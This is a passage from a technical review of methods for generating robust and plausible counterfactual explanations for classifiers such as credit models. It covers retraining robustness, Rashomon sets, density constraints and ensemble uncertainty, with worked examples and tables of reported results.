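Selection bias should produce rates below one half. In the extreme case, the counterfactual is an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one network, and the other networks classify it the same way as the original input. The evidence is indirect because Black and colleagues did not set out to measure selection bias and their searches only approximate the closest counterfactual.

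Counterfactuals for simpler models are not necessarily more likely to survive retraining. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, compared small neural networks with logistic regression. They checked counterfactuals against 30 models trained on the original data plus new examples, and against 30 trained on new examples alone. One method they tested looks for realistic counterfactuals but does not account for retraining. On HELOC, its counterfactuals for the networks stayed valid 80% of the time in the first test and 65% in the second. For logistic regression, the rate was 42% in both. A new seed would hardly change a logistic regression model, which usually has a single best solution, but new data clearly can.

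### Why a high score is not enough

Aiming further past the boundary helps a counterfactual survive when the model is linear, because there is only one boundary to move away from. A network can have several, and Black and colleagues prove that moving away from one can bring a point closer to another. In their experiments, the length of the recommended change explained only 17% of the variation in survival on one data set and at most 6% on the others.

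Aiming for a higher score can also fail, because a high score doesn't guarantee that a point is far from the boundary. Suppose two points both score 0.9 and the boundary is at 0.5. Around the first point, the score falls by at most 0.04 per $1,000, so the boundary is at least $10,000 away. Around the second, it falls by 0.4 per $1,000, so the boundary may be only $1,000 away. If retraining moves the boundary by $2,000, the first point will stay on the same side, but the second may not.

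A function's local Lipschitz constant, K, is the largest rate at which the function can change within a region. A point with score p is at least (p − 0.5) / K from the boundary, provided that K applies all the way to the boundary. A high score therefore guarantees a wide margin only if K is low.

Black and colleagues support this with a theorem about networks in which only the last layer changes. It limits how much the average slope of the score around a counterfactual can change, which indicates how far nearby boundaries may shift. The limit has the form

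K · (A + C)

where K is now the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last. A gets smaller when the old and new models are both confident. C depends only on the size of the last layer's weights and how far they can move. Confidence can reduce A but has no effect on C, whereas a lower K reduces the whole limit. The theorem doesn't directly limit the chance that a counterfactual becomes invalid, and it does not cover retraining of the whole network.

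A low K does not always help. If retraining lowered every score by 0.1, both points in the example would drop to 0.8 and remain valid. Whether the slope matters therefore depends on how retraining changes a model, which only experiments can show.

Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an existing counterfactual x and looks for a better one within a distance δ. The first version of its objective is

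maximise σ(x′) − K(x′)

where σ(x′) is the score and K(x′) is the Lipschitz constant of the score in the chosen region. The new point must also stay in the target class. Calculating K at every step is expensive, so after several simplifications the researchers use

maximise ∫₀¹ σ(t · x′) dt over all x′ within δ of x

The integral is the average score along a straight line from an all-zeros input to the candidate, approximated with ten points. If the score is 0.1 for the first half of the line and 0.9 for the second, the average is 0.5. If it jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 only in the last tenth, the average is 0.18. The search therefore prefers candidates whose high score does not depend on a sudden jump.

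This is a rough substitute for K. It covers only one line, so the score may still fall steeply in other directions. The meaning of an all-zeros input also depends on how the features are scaled.

Even so, the method worked well. The table gives results for networks with new random seeds. Distances are comparable only within a row.

| Data set | Closest: still valid | Stable Neighbor Search: still valid | Closest: distance | Stable Neighbor Search: distance |
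|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 44% | 94% | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 28% | 96% | 2.65 | 4.68 |
| HELOC | 39% | 100% | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Epileptic seizures | 23% | 87% | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 51% | 100% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 70% | 100% | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The added distance ranges from 17% of the original distance on the seizure data to more than fourteen times the original on HELOC. An applicant might reasonably turn down a guarantee that adds that much distance. The main comparison also doesn't include a method that raises only the score, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding steep slopes.

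### Protection against every model that fits about as well

Stable Neighbor Search has no guarantee for any particular set of future models. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) starts by defining such a set, the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose training loss is within a small allowance ε of the best model's. These models fit about equally well but can disagree about individual applicants, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

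Listing every such model is impossible, so ElliCE approximates the set by an ellipsoid around the best model. If θ̂ is the best model's list of weights and θ is another model's, the second model is inside when

½ · (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the loss rises more sharply, because the data determine the weights better in those directions.

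For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a point x has an exact formula:

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

The first term is the best model's raw score, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty about the weights. ElliCE searches for the nearest point where this lowest score still reaches the approval threshold.

Suppose ε is 0.02 and H has the value 100 for the weight on balance, 4 for the weight on income and zero elsewhere. For an applicant with a balance of 1 and an income of 0, the penalty is √(0.04 / 100) = 0.02. If those values are swapped, it is √(0.04 / 4) = 0.1. If both features raise the best model's score equally, ElliCE will favor changing the balance, because the weight on balance varies less across the models.

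Every model in the ellipsoid approves the resulting counterfactual, and for linear models the solution is unique. If the applicant's own data changes slightly, her counterfactual moves by no more than that change. But this bound assumes that the best model and the ellipsoid stay the same, so it does not show that retraining would produce a similar counterfactual.

These guarantees require H to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which a penalty on large weights ensures. For a neural network, the method treats all layers except the last as fixed. The counterfactual remains valid for every last layer in the ellipsoid, but the results on uniqueness and small changes apply only in the network's internal representation of the inputs. Retraining a network from a new seed changes every layer, so the guarantee does not cover it. Even for logistic regression,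 the ellipsoid only approximates the Rashomon set, so a model that fits equally well may lie outside it.

Turbal and colleagues therefore also tested ElliCE on models outside its guarantee. They counted a counterfactual as robust only if every model in a test group gave it the desired outcome. For small networks trained on diabetes data, 98% of ElliCE's counterfactuals passed when tested on retrained networks, at an average distance of 2.15 from the original inputs. When tested on networks with deliberately altered weights, 98% passed again, but at a distance of 3.22. ROAR, an older method that protects against limited changes in a model's weights, produced counterfactuals closer to the original inputs, at a distance of 1.86, but 86% passed the first test and 31% the second.

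The high pass rates depend partly on tuning, because the researchers chose ε on separate validation data to make the counterfactuals as robust as possible. A bank would have to choose ε without knowing what its next model will be. The researchers also prove that the distance always grows with ε, as long as the applicant has to change anything.

Kostrzewa and colleagues train 40 models on resampled data and let the user set the minimum average probability that these models must assign to the wanted class. For networks on HELOC, raising this minimum from 0.7 to 0.9 increased validity under models trained on new data from 93% to 98%, but made the recommended changes 48% larger. Their method has no formal guarantee.

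### One recommendation for several models

A bank may be choosing between a logistic regression and a network, which no single ellipsoid of weights can contain. In November 2026, Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, proposed a method for any finite list of models h₁ to hₙ, whatever their type. Instead of minimising the cost, it fixes a budget δ and solves

minimise maxᵢ ℓ(hᵢ(x′), 1) over all x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ δ

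where ℓ is a loss that falls as a model's score for the wanted class rises. The aim is therefore to raise the lowest score on the list as far as the applicant's budget allows. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the affordable change with the lowest weighted loss.
3. Increase the weights of the models that like this change least, and repeat.

After T rounds, the gap between the result and the best achievable worst-case loss is at most

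2B · √(ln n / T) + the average search error

where B is the largest possible loss. With 24 models, a largest loss of 1 and 200 rounds, the first term is about 0.25. Bringing it down to 0.005, the target in the experiments, would take about half a million rounds. In practice the method did much better than this limit. Except on Give Me Some Credit, the share of people whose advice satisfied all the models was the same after 200 rounds as after 1,000 in 132 of 135 settings.

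The guarantee requires a known limit on the error of each search. The guarantee covers the whole series of changes the algorithm finds, and averaging them into one recommendation is safe only if the losses and the set of feasible changes are convex. For neural networks, Jabbari uses a local search with no known limit on its error, so the guarantee does not apply. Even a perfect solution may not work for every model, since there may be no feasible point that all of them classify favorably.

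Protection against the listed models may also not extend to others. In one experiment, Jabbari gave the method 24 linear models and tested its recommendations on 50 more from an ellipsoid like ElliCE's. The table shows how often a recommendation produced the desired outcome under every model in a group. Budgets are distances in standardised features.

| Data set and budget | Jabbari: 24 listed | Jabbari: 50 new | ElliCE: 24 listed | ElliCE: 50 new |
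|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 5 | 100% | 99% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Polish bankruptcies, 5 | 97% | 96% | 73.5% | 74% |
| COMPAS (reoffending), 5 | 94% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, counterfactuals that were valid for all 24 listed models were never valid for all 50 new ones. ElliCE did far better there because it protects against every model in the ellipsoid, but it did much worse on German Credit.

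Jabbari also tested the shortest change that all 12 listed networks approve. All 50 new networks approved it in at most 2% of cases. The problem is the same as with the closest counterfactual. The change ends on the edge of the region where all 12 networks approve, so it has no margin for differences in another network.

A shared recommendation can fail more often because some model accepts no change within the budget than because the models require different changes. For 24 linear models on German Credit with a budget of 2, a single model would accept some change within the budget in 92.5% of cases. For 64.4% of people, every model would accept one, though not necessarily the same one. One change could satisfy all 24 models for 57.2% of people. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore comes from people who could not satisfy the strictest model within the budget. With a budget of 5,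 the method found a common recommendation for 99.7% of people.

A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for two years, whatever its next model predicts. The applicant would then not need to save extra in case the model changed, and the bank would bear the risk that the $14,000 target was too low.

### New advice from a noisier model

Christodoulou and Sun studied stability instead, using about 100,000 counterfactuals. They made copies of each data set with increasing amounts of noise by adding normally distributed errors to the features and flipping some of the labels. They chose the noise levels so that accuracy would fall at a roughly steady rate. They then trained new classifiers on each copy and compared the counterfactuals with those from the least noisy one. Their measure of the shift is

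Σ wⱼ · |aⱼ − bⱼ| / Σ wⱼ · |bⱼ|

where b is the counterfactual from the least noisy copy, a is the new one and w adjusts for how much each feature varies. If balance were the only feature and the target rose from $14,000 to $16,000, the shift would be 2/14, or about 14%. The amount the applicant has to save would rise by 20%, from $10,000 to $12,000. A doubling of the shift therefore does not mean that the recommended change has doubled.

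On two synthetic data sets with 10 and 40 features, half of them categorical, a 25% loss of accuracy doubled the shift on one and tripled it on the other. The shift levelled off once accuracy had fallen to about 0.7. Christodoulou and Sun call the effect disproportionate, but this ratio depends heavily on the starting point. The shift is zero when a counterfactual is compared with itself, so a small shift can double or triple even if the advice has changed little.

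On the simplest data set, which has two features, the shift did not always grow with noise. For logistic regression with an exact search, the median shift was 0 at low noise, 0.30 at medium and 0.18 at high.

Some of the instability came from how the methods searched for counterfactuals. DiCE searched at random because its other search option did not work in the team's software. At low noise, its median shift for logistic regression on the same data was already 0.82, compared with 0 for the exact search. DiCE was apparently giving very different explanations for a model that had hardly changed.

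This matters for the paper's most striking example, which also uses DiCE. On census data, a model misclassified a 28-year-old as low-income. At four increasing noise levels, the counterfactuals changed the person's age to 25, 25, 61 and 19, with capital gains ranging from about $41,000 to $82,000. Accuracy fell by less than 10% across these noise levels. The explanations are too inconsistent to make sense of, but they don't show how much the model's boundary moved.

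No pairing of model and search method was always the most stable. Exact searches with logistic regression gave stable counterfactuals on some synthetic data but very unstable ones on German Credit, where DiCE and another method, NICE, were more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, random forests were more accurate than neural networks at the highest noise levels, but their NICE counterfactuals shifted more. A bank that chooses its model only for accuracy may therefore get less stable explanations. For Bayesian logistic regression, using the full range of plausible weights instead of their average made almost no difference.

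The experiments cannot show which kind of uncertainty caused the shifts. Christodoulou and Sun describe the added noise as aleatoric, but it also makes the boundary harder to estimate from a limited sample, so it adds epistemic uncertainty too. To add epistemic uncertainty, they left out some features or changed the shape of the noise, and found little further effect. But leaving out a feature can make classes overlap, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman class as aleatoric uncertainty.

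Overlap can make a boundary less stable even if the model's errors stay the same size. If a model's scores are 0.02 too low and rise by 0.02 per $1,000, the boundary moves by $1,000. If noise flattens that slope to 0.005 per $1,000, the same error moves the boundary by $4,000.

### Closer is not the same as more consistent

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (July 2025) seem at first sight to have found the opposite. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, they report that counterfactuals were more consistent when aleatoric uncertainty was higher, on ten data sets. They recommend showing people counterfactuals when their predictions have high aleatoric uncertainty, and explanations based on feature importance when it is low.

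The two results concern different quantities. Zhu and colleagues measure uncertainty at the factual instance, and they define dissimilarity as the distance from that instance to its counterfactual, the nearest training example with a label other than the predicted class. In this test they do not retrain the model, add noise or compare one counterfactual with another. Their result therefore means that people whose class is uncertain tend to be close to an example of another class.

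For one of the three main measures, greater uncertainty goes with a shorter distance almost by construction. The measure is high when the labels of a person's seven nearest neighbours conflict, so at least one neighbour with a different label must be nearby. The table shows the range of rank correlations between aleatoric uncertainty and distance, where −1 would mean that greater uncertainty always goes with a shorter distance.

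| Measure of aleatoric uncertainty | Strongest negative correlation | Weakest or most positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the seven nearest neighbours | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| Relative distance to the centre of each class | −0.73 | −0.04 |
| Random forest | −0.69 | 0.30 |

With the random forest, which uses the entropy formula described earlier, the correlation was positive on two data sets and close to zero on several others. So even when read only as a statement about distance, the finding is less general than the claim about ten data sets suggests.

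Part of the apparent conflict arises because Zhu and colleagues measured uncertainty at the factual instance, while Christodoulou and Sun raised the noise in the whole data set and did not measure uncertainty at the factual instance or the counterfactual. They also measured different outcomes, and this difference matters more. An applicant with a score of 0.45 may need only another $2,500 in savings, so her counterfactual is very close. If the classes overlap and the score rises slowly, retraining could still move her savings target by several thousand dollars. The advice she received would then be consistent in Zhu and colleagues' sense but unstable in Christodoulou and Sun's.

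## Choosing counterfactuals by data density

A bank can guard against advice based on few cases by requiring a counterfactual to resemble many past customers. The usual measure of this is density, the share of cases per unit of feature space around a point. If 6% of approved customers have balances between $13,500 and $14,500, the density of approved customers at $14,000 is about 0.06 per $1,000.

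Density can enter the search as a threshold, a penalty or a weight along a path. A threshold excludes every point where density is too low. A penalty makes low-density points score worse, so the search balances density against distance. Path weights also account for the density of the points between the applicant and her target, which matters if she can reach a typical profile only through combinations of features that hardly anyone has.

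### A path through past cases

FACE, the algorithm of Poyiadzi and colleagues, gives a path γ the cost

∫ −log p(γ(t)) · |γ′(t)| dt

where p is the density and |γ′(t)| dt is the length of a tiny piece of the path. Each piece costs its length times −log p, so travel through sparse regions is expensive. To keep the search manageable, FACE considers only paths that step from one data point to another.

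Suppose A is the applicant and B to F are past applicants. B, C and D have progressively larger balances than A. E and F have the same small balance as A but progressively higher incomes, a combination that few customers have. Neighbours in the rows A, B, C, D and A, E, F are one unit apart.

1. Link every pair of points no further apart than a chosen limit. With a limit of 1.2, the links are A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E and E–F.
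2. Multiply the length of each link by −log of the density at its midpoint.
3. Select as targets the points whose score and density are both high enough. Here only D and F reach the required score of 0.75, and both pass the density threshold.
4. Find the cheapest route to any target with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network.

| Link | Length | Density at midpoint | Cost |
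|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B–C | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| C–D | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| A–E | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| E–F | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The route to D has a total weight of 2.30, and the route to F has a total weight of 5.30. FACE therefore recommends D, although F is closer. The applicant can use B and C as intermediate goals. The bank can delete links that represent impossible changes, such as a change of sex, and the applicant can delete links for changes she is unwilling to make.

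The result depends on the settings. If every density in the table were 100 times smaller, each unit of length would add 4.6 more to a path's total, and F would be chosen with a total of 14.5 against 16.1. A difference this large could easily arise, because the numerical size of a density depends on the units and number of features. The limit on link length also matters, because a long link can cross an empty region if the density at its midpoint is high. In tests on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual with strict settings and bad ones with loose settings.

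FACE also needs the training data whenever it runs, and its target is always a real person's record. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2025) instead estimates the density once and then looks for a low-effort path anywhere in feature space, which avoids showing one customer's data to another.

The applicant may still be unable to follow a dense path. B, C and D are three different people, and perhaps nobody ever moved from one position to the next. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that density helps to show whether a profile is realistic for someone, but recourse requires a profile that this particular applicant could reach. They propose comparing the recommended change with changes recorded in individuals over time, though such records don't show which changes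 were deliberate.

### A minimum density in convex form

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, use a threshold. They look for the closest point that the classifier puts in the target class and that satisfies

p(x′ | target class) ≥ δ

The region that satisfies this condition can have an irregular shape, which makes the closest point hard to find. Artelt and Hammer first model the class as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters. They then replace the sum with its largest term. A single bell is higher than δ only inside an ellipsoid, so the condition for cluster j becomes

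(x′ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x′ − μⱼ) + cⱼ ≤ −2 log δ

where μⱼ is the cluster's centre, Σⱼ describes its shape and cⱼ is a constant. An ellipsoid is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. For a linear classifier, a solver can therefore find the exact closest point in each ellipsoid, and the method keeps the closest of these. The largest term is never more than the whole sum, so every accepted point has at least the required density under the mixture model.

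They set δ to the median density of the training examples in the target class, so about half of the customers the bank actually approved would count as implausible.

The threshold also makes the recommended changes larger. With a linear classifier on five data sets, the median distance grew by a factor of 1.9 to 9.6. On the house-price data, the distance nearly doubled while the median log density rose only from −39.5 to −38.1.

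Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier never makes a mistake, the density condition alone determines the counterfactual. Such a classifier assigns every point where the target class is dense enough to that class, so all perfect classifiers have the same counterfactuals. A weaker version of the theorem only requires the classifier to be right about the input and the closest sufficiently dense point of the target class. This may explain why a linear classifier and a decision tree gave nearly identical density-constrained counterfactuals for images of digits, although their closest counterfactuals differed. Such similarity helps an applicant who expects a new model, but not an auditor who wants to find the boundary.

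### Estimating density with a normalising flow

Gaussian mixtures can fit badly when the data have a complicated shape or many features. A normalising flow is a more flexible model that stretches and shifts a simple distribution, usually a normal one, until it matches the data. If z follows the normal distribution and x is the result, then

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det ∂x/∂z|

The last term corrects for stretching, since spreading the same cases over more space lowers their density. Suppose the balances of the bank's approved customers are 10 + 4z, in thousands of dollars. A balance of $14,000 corresponds to z = 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. The transformation stretches distances by a factor of 4, so the density at $14,000 is 0.242 / 4, or about 0.06 per $1,000.

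Real flows chain many such steps, and neural networks set the amounts. In RealNVP, a common design, each step leaves half of the features unchanged and uses them to calculate how far to stretch and shift the others. This makes the step easy to reverse and its stretching easy to calculate. Training adjusts the networks so that the observed data get the highest possible density. *FlowCF* (2026) notes that these flows can use only reversible steps, and avoids this restriction with flow matching, which learns to move points from one distribution to another. *CounterFlow* (2026) also uses flow matching, but keeps Artelt and Hammer's definition of a plausible counterfactual.

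Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, turn the density threshold into a penalty. Their method, PPCEF, minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · [max(0.5 + ε − f(x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | target class), 0)]

The first penalty disappears once the score is slightly above 0.5, and the second once the density reaches δ. The weight λ is set to 100, which is high enough that the search nearly always meets both conditions.

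For logistic regression on seven data sets, 99% to 100% of PPCEF's counterfactuals reached the required density, compared with at most 39% for Wachter and colleagues' method and at most 40% for Artelt and Hammer's. Artelt and Hammer's method found no counterfactuals on HELOC, which has 23 features. But the density scores apparently came from the same flow that PPCEF optimises, which favours PPCEF.

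A larger benchmark, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), compared 14 methods on 18 data sets. No method was best on every criterion. PPCEF combined near-perfect validity with high density, while methods that stay closest to the input could produce counterfactuals in sparse regions. The benchmark has a similar limitation, because two of its developers also worked on PPCEF and it too measures plausibility with a flow.

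### Steering towards the target class

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) uses density to find counterfactuals that several models assign to the target class. Its method, DensityFlow, relies on the density of the target class because overall density can be high where most of the data belongs to the other class. For example, thousands of past applicants may have had balances near $5,000, and nearly all of them may have been refused. If the model mistakenly approves a small pocket of points there, a search guided by overall density could recommend one.

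To estimate the density of each class, Tan and colleagues add random noise points, spread evenly over a box that contains the data, and train a classifier to tell refused applicants, approved applicants and noise apart. Suppose that one small region contains 30 approved applicants and 10 noise points, and another of the same size contains 1 and 10. The odds of "approved" against "noise" are 3 in the first region and 0.1 in the second. Noise is equally common everywhere, so approved applicants must be 30 times denser in the first. For a perfectly trained classifier,

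S(x) = log p(x | target class) + constant

where S(x) is the logarithm of those odds.

The method's trust region consists of points where S(x) is high enough. At the default setting, the penalty applies when noise is more than five times as likely as the target class, so it would apply in the second region but not the first. Raising the ratio of noise to data shrinks the trust region.

A second network learns a velocity for every point in feature space, and these velocities move a refused applicant along a smooth path to a counterfactual. Its training objective rewards validity and penalises both the effort of moving and low data density at the end of the path. Penalising low density along the whole path made little difference in most tests. The researchers also adjust the classifier to match the average predictions of the models under test. To save queries, they do this only at points that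 the paths reach. For each applicant, DensityFlow tries 30 slightly different starting points and keeps the valid result that needs the least movement.

DensityFlow and four earlier methods were tested on seven kinds of model, including nearest neighbours, random forests and neural networks. Validity is the average share of these models that assign a counterfactual to the desired class. For each real data set, the table compares DensityFlow with the earlier method that had the highest validity.

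| Data set | Best earlier method: validity | Best earlier method: distance | DensityFlow: validity | DensityFlow: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 75.2% | 2.61 | 90.1% | 1.60 |
| COMPAS | 61.0% | 1.54 | 72.9% | 1.18 |
| HELOC | 76.5% | 1.64 | 75.7% | 1.81 |
| Blood donation | 50.9% | 1.55 | 66.2% | 1.53 |

DensityFlow did better on both measures in three of the four data sets. On four artificial data sets, its validity was between 96% and 99.7%, but the best earlier method was never more than 3 points behind. Two of the earlier methods had access to only one neural network when generating counterfactuals, so testing them on all seven models put them at a disadvantage.

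DensityFlow was trained and evaluated with the same seven models, so the results don't show how reliably its counterfactuals would remain valid after retraining or on an unfamiliar model. Jabbari's experiments show that robustness to known models may not extend to new ones.

Removing the density component lowered validity by 4 points on HELOC, 9 on the census and COMPAS data, and 17 on blood donation. The HELOC difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Replacing the noise-based estimate with local outlier factor, a standard measure of how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours, changed validity by at most 2 points on three data sets and raised it by 3 on blood donation. Density guidance seems to help, but the choice of estimate may matter less.

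### Do models agree more where data are dense?

The theory behind DensityFlow assumes that models always disagree less at points where the target class is denser. If μ is the models' average score at a counterfactual, σ² the variance of their scores and t the threshold for approval, the chance that a randomly chosen model refuses it is at most

σ² / (σ² + (μ − t)²)

provided that μ is above t. With an average score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 20%. Halving the standard deviation reduces it to 6%. Under the assumption, a denser counterfactual has a lower σ and therefore a lower limit, if the average score stays the same.

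On the four real data sets, Tan and colleagues found that models tended to disagree more where data were sparse, but the rank correlations between low density and disagreement were only 0.19 to 0.24. Disagreement in the sparsest fifth of the test points was 1.6 to 2 times as high as in the densest fifth. Density therefore helps to identify the riskiest regions, but is of little use for predicting which of two points of fairly ordinary density the models will agree on.

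Low disagreement between models isn't enough either. If the average score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the limit is 50%. PPCEF targets scores just past 0.5. When Kostrzewa and colleagues tested it on diabetes data, on average fewer than 40% of retrained logistic regression models accepted its counterfactuals. Their method, which requires agreement between models, raised acceptance to at least 96% but made the changes about 2.5 times as large.

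The assumption can fail where a boundary runs through dense data. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, who found that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Models whose boundaries have different shapes can also disagree however much data there is, because a straight boundary cannot follow a curved one. And similar models can agree even where data are sparse.

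### Dense regions with even odds

Even when all the models predict the same outcome, that outcome may not be likely in reality. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 customers who repaid and 1,000 who defaulted.

| Balance | Repaid | Defaulted | Share of all who repaid | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $10,000 | 200 | 550 | 20% | 27% |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 400 | 400 | 40% | 50% |
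| $20,000 to $30,000 | 300 | 45 | 30% | 87% |
| $30,000 to $40,000 | 100 | 5 | 10% | 95% |

The bands are equally wide, so each band's share of all customers who repaid is proportional to the density of the target class in that band. That density is highest between $10,000 and $20,000, where half of the customers defaulted. If the bank required a share of more than 30%, only this band would qualify, so the stricter density threshold would exclude the customers most likely to repay.

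To find the chance of repayment, the bank has to compare the densities of both classes and account for how common each class is. Density methods need a separate condition for this, such as FACE's minimum score, which works only if the scores match real repayment rates. Fokkema and colleagues therefore argue that realistic counterfactuals reduce errors only by luck.

### Many features and conflicting measures

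Density is harder to estimate with more features, because the same data have to cover far more combinations. Distance to the nearest examples, which Gemou and colleagues use for embeddings, has a related problem.

The width of DensityFlow's noise box depends on the most extreme value in the training data, so one customer twice as extreme as anyone else would double the width in every dimension. With HELOC's 23 features, the noise would spread over about 8 million times the volume, and the minimum density would fall by the same factor. In DensityFlow's experiments, results were stable over a moderate range of box sizes, but narrow boxes substantially reduced validity.

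To handle a data set with nearly 170 columns, the method was allowed to change only the features that best predicted the label. Average validity was 86% with five features and 80% with twenty, and the changes were larger with twenty. Keeping the other features fixed can produce impossible combinations. Tan and colleagues give the example of a water sample whose acidity changes greatly while its electrical conductivity stays the same.

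Which cases count as typical can also depend on the measure. The rank correlations between Tan and colleagues' density score and six standard measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. In Wielopolski and colleagues' tests on HELOC, all of PPCEF's counterfactuals for logistic regression passed the density threshold, but their average local outlier factor was about 65 million, when a normal value is close to 1. A few extreme cases probably dominate that average, but even those met the flow's threshold for plausibility.

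Even a perfect density estimate depends on how the bank records its data. Suppose the density of approved customers is 0.06 per $1,000 at a balance of $2,000 and 0.01 per $1,000 at $20,000. If the bank records the natural logarithm of the balance, each density is multiplied by the balance in thousands. For the same customers, the densities become 0.12 and 0.20, so the larger balance is now more typical.

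### People with few precedents

Poyiadzi and colleagues want to prevent advice such as telling a life insurance applicant with a severe disability to do more sport. But if the insurer has approved few people with that disability, the densest regions of approved applicants contain people without it. A method that is not allowed to change the disability could then fail to find a target in a dense region for this applicant, even if a realistic target exists.

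Tan and colleagues checked for a related problem in the census data, where 85% of the high earners are men. They generated counterfactuals for low earners, half of them women, and 57% of the counterfactuals were men and 43% were women. They describe this shift as mild. It means that at least one in seven of the women received a counterfactual in which she was a man.

Their example of reasonable advice is for a 19-year-old woman who works 12 hours a week. In her counterfactual she is 30 and married, with a degree and a full-time professional job in the federal government. People like this are common among high earners, but she would need 11 years to reach that age.

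A bank could fix characteristics such as sex and estimate density separately within each group, but the estimates would be least reliable for the smallest groups. Tan and colleagues recommend combining density with application-specific rules and reporting results separately for unusual cases and relevant groups. They acknowledge that some meaningful cases are rare. A low density does not show whether a combination is one of these cases or impossible.

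## Choosing counterfactuals by the model's uncertainty

A bank can also judge a counterfactual by its own model's predictions, without a separate density estimate. The members of an ensemble tend to give similar scores near 0.5 where the classes overlap, and different scores where data are sparse. In the previous example, half of the customers with balances between $10,000 and $20,000 defaulted. That range passes a density threshold because it contains so many customers who repaid. A good ensemble would give it scores near 0.5, so a limit on aleatoric uncertainty would exclude it.

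### Raising the ensemble's average prediction

Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) introduced this way of searching in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. They wanted counterfactuals to be realistic and unambiguous. When a search turns an image of a 9 into a 4, the result is unrealistic if it doesn't look like a normal 4, and ambiguous if it could be either digit. They expected realistic images to have low epistemic uncertainty and unambiguous ones to have low aleatoric uncertainty.

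Their argument about realism starts from Bayes' rule. The density of the target class y′ at a point x′ is proportional to

p(y′ | x′) · p(x′)

The classifier estimates the first factor, the probability of the target class. The second is the density of the data as a whole, which other methods estimate with a separate generative model. Schut and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty as a substitute, assuming that it rises with distance from the training data.

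They begin with the objective

minimise λ · ℓ(x′, y′) + h(x′)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the target probability rises, and h is the total entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. They then drop h. The loss reaches its minimum of zero only when the average target probability is 1, and there the entropy is zero as well. An average of 1 also requires every member to output 1, so neither ambiguity nor disagreement remains.

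In practice the search stops before the average score reaches 1. With two classes, an average of 0.99 gives a total uncertainty of 0.08 bits, so neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part can exceed that. A lower target allows more uncertainty. Suppose two members both score one candidate 0.9, but score another 1.0 and 0.8. Both candidates average 0.9 and have a total uncertainty of 0.47 bits, but the epistemic part is zero for the first and 0.11 bits for the second. A rule that stops at an average of 0.9 would accept either candidate.

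The search adapts an attack called JSMA, which produces adversarial examples:

1. Calculate how strongly each feature affects the loss, averaged over the ensemble.
2. Change the feature with the strongest effect by a fixed step, in the direction that helps the target class.
3. Repeat until the average target probability is high enough or the steps run out.

The objective has no distance term. Changing one feature at a time tends to keep the number of changed features low, but doesn't guarantee the smallest change. A bank could hold fixed the features that an applicant can't change. The experiment on handwritten digits used 50 networks and a target probability of 0.99, and changed each pixel at most five times.

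The team measured realism with a score called IM1, which uses two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The team trained one only on the target class and the other only on the original class. IM1 divides the first network's reconstruction error by the second's, so a score below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the target class. The table compares the method with JSMA and with an earlier method by Van Looveren and Klaise, which steers towards a typical example of the target class. Distances are comparable only within a row.

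| Data set | Schut: IM1 | JSMA: IM1 | Van Looveren: IM1 | Schut: distance | JSMA: distance | Van Looveren: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 38.3 | 14.4 | 47.7 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 1.06 | 2.81 | 2.57 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Boston house prices | 0.85 | 1.50 | 2.55 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The new method had the best realism scores, but on the two tabular datasets its changes were about twice as large as the other methods'. Its lead on the cancer data is also uncertain, because Van Looveren and Klaise had reported about as good a score for their own method, and Schut and colleagues could not reproduce that score.

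IM1 at least passed a basic check. A related score, IM2, gave similar values to real digits and to images from a different data set, so the team left it out.

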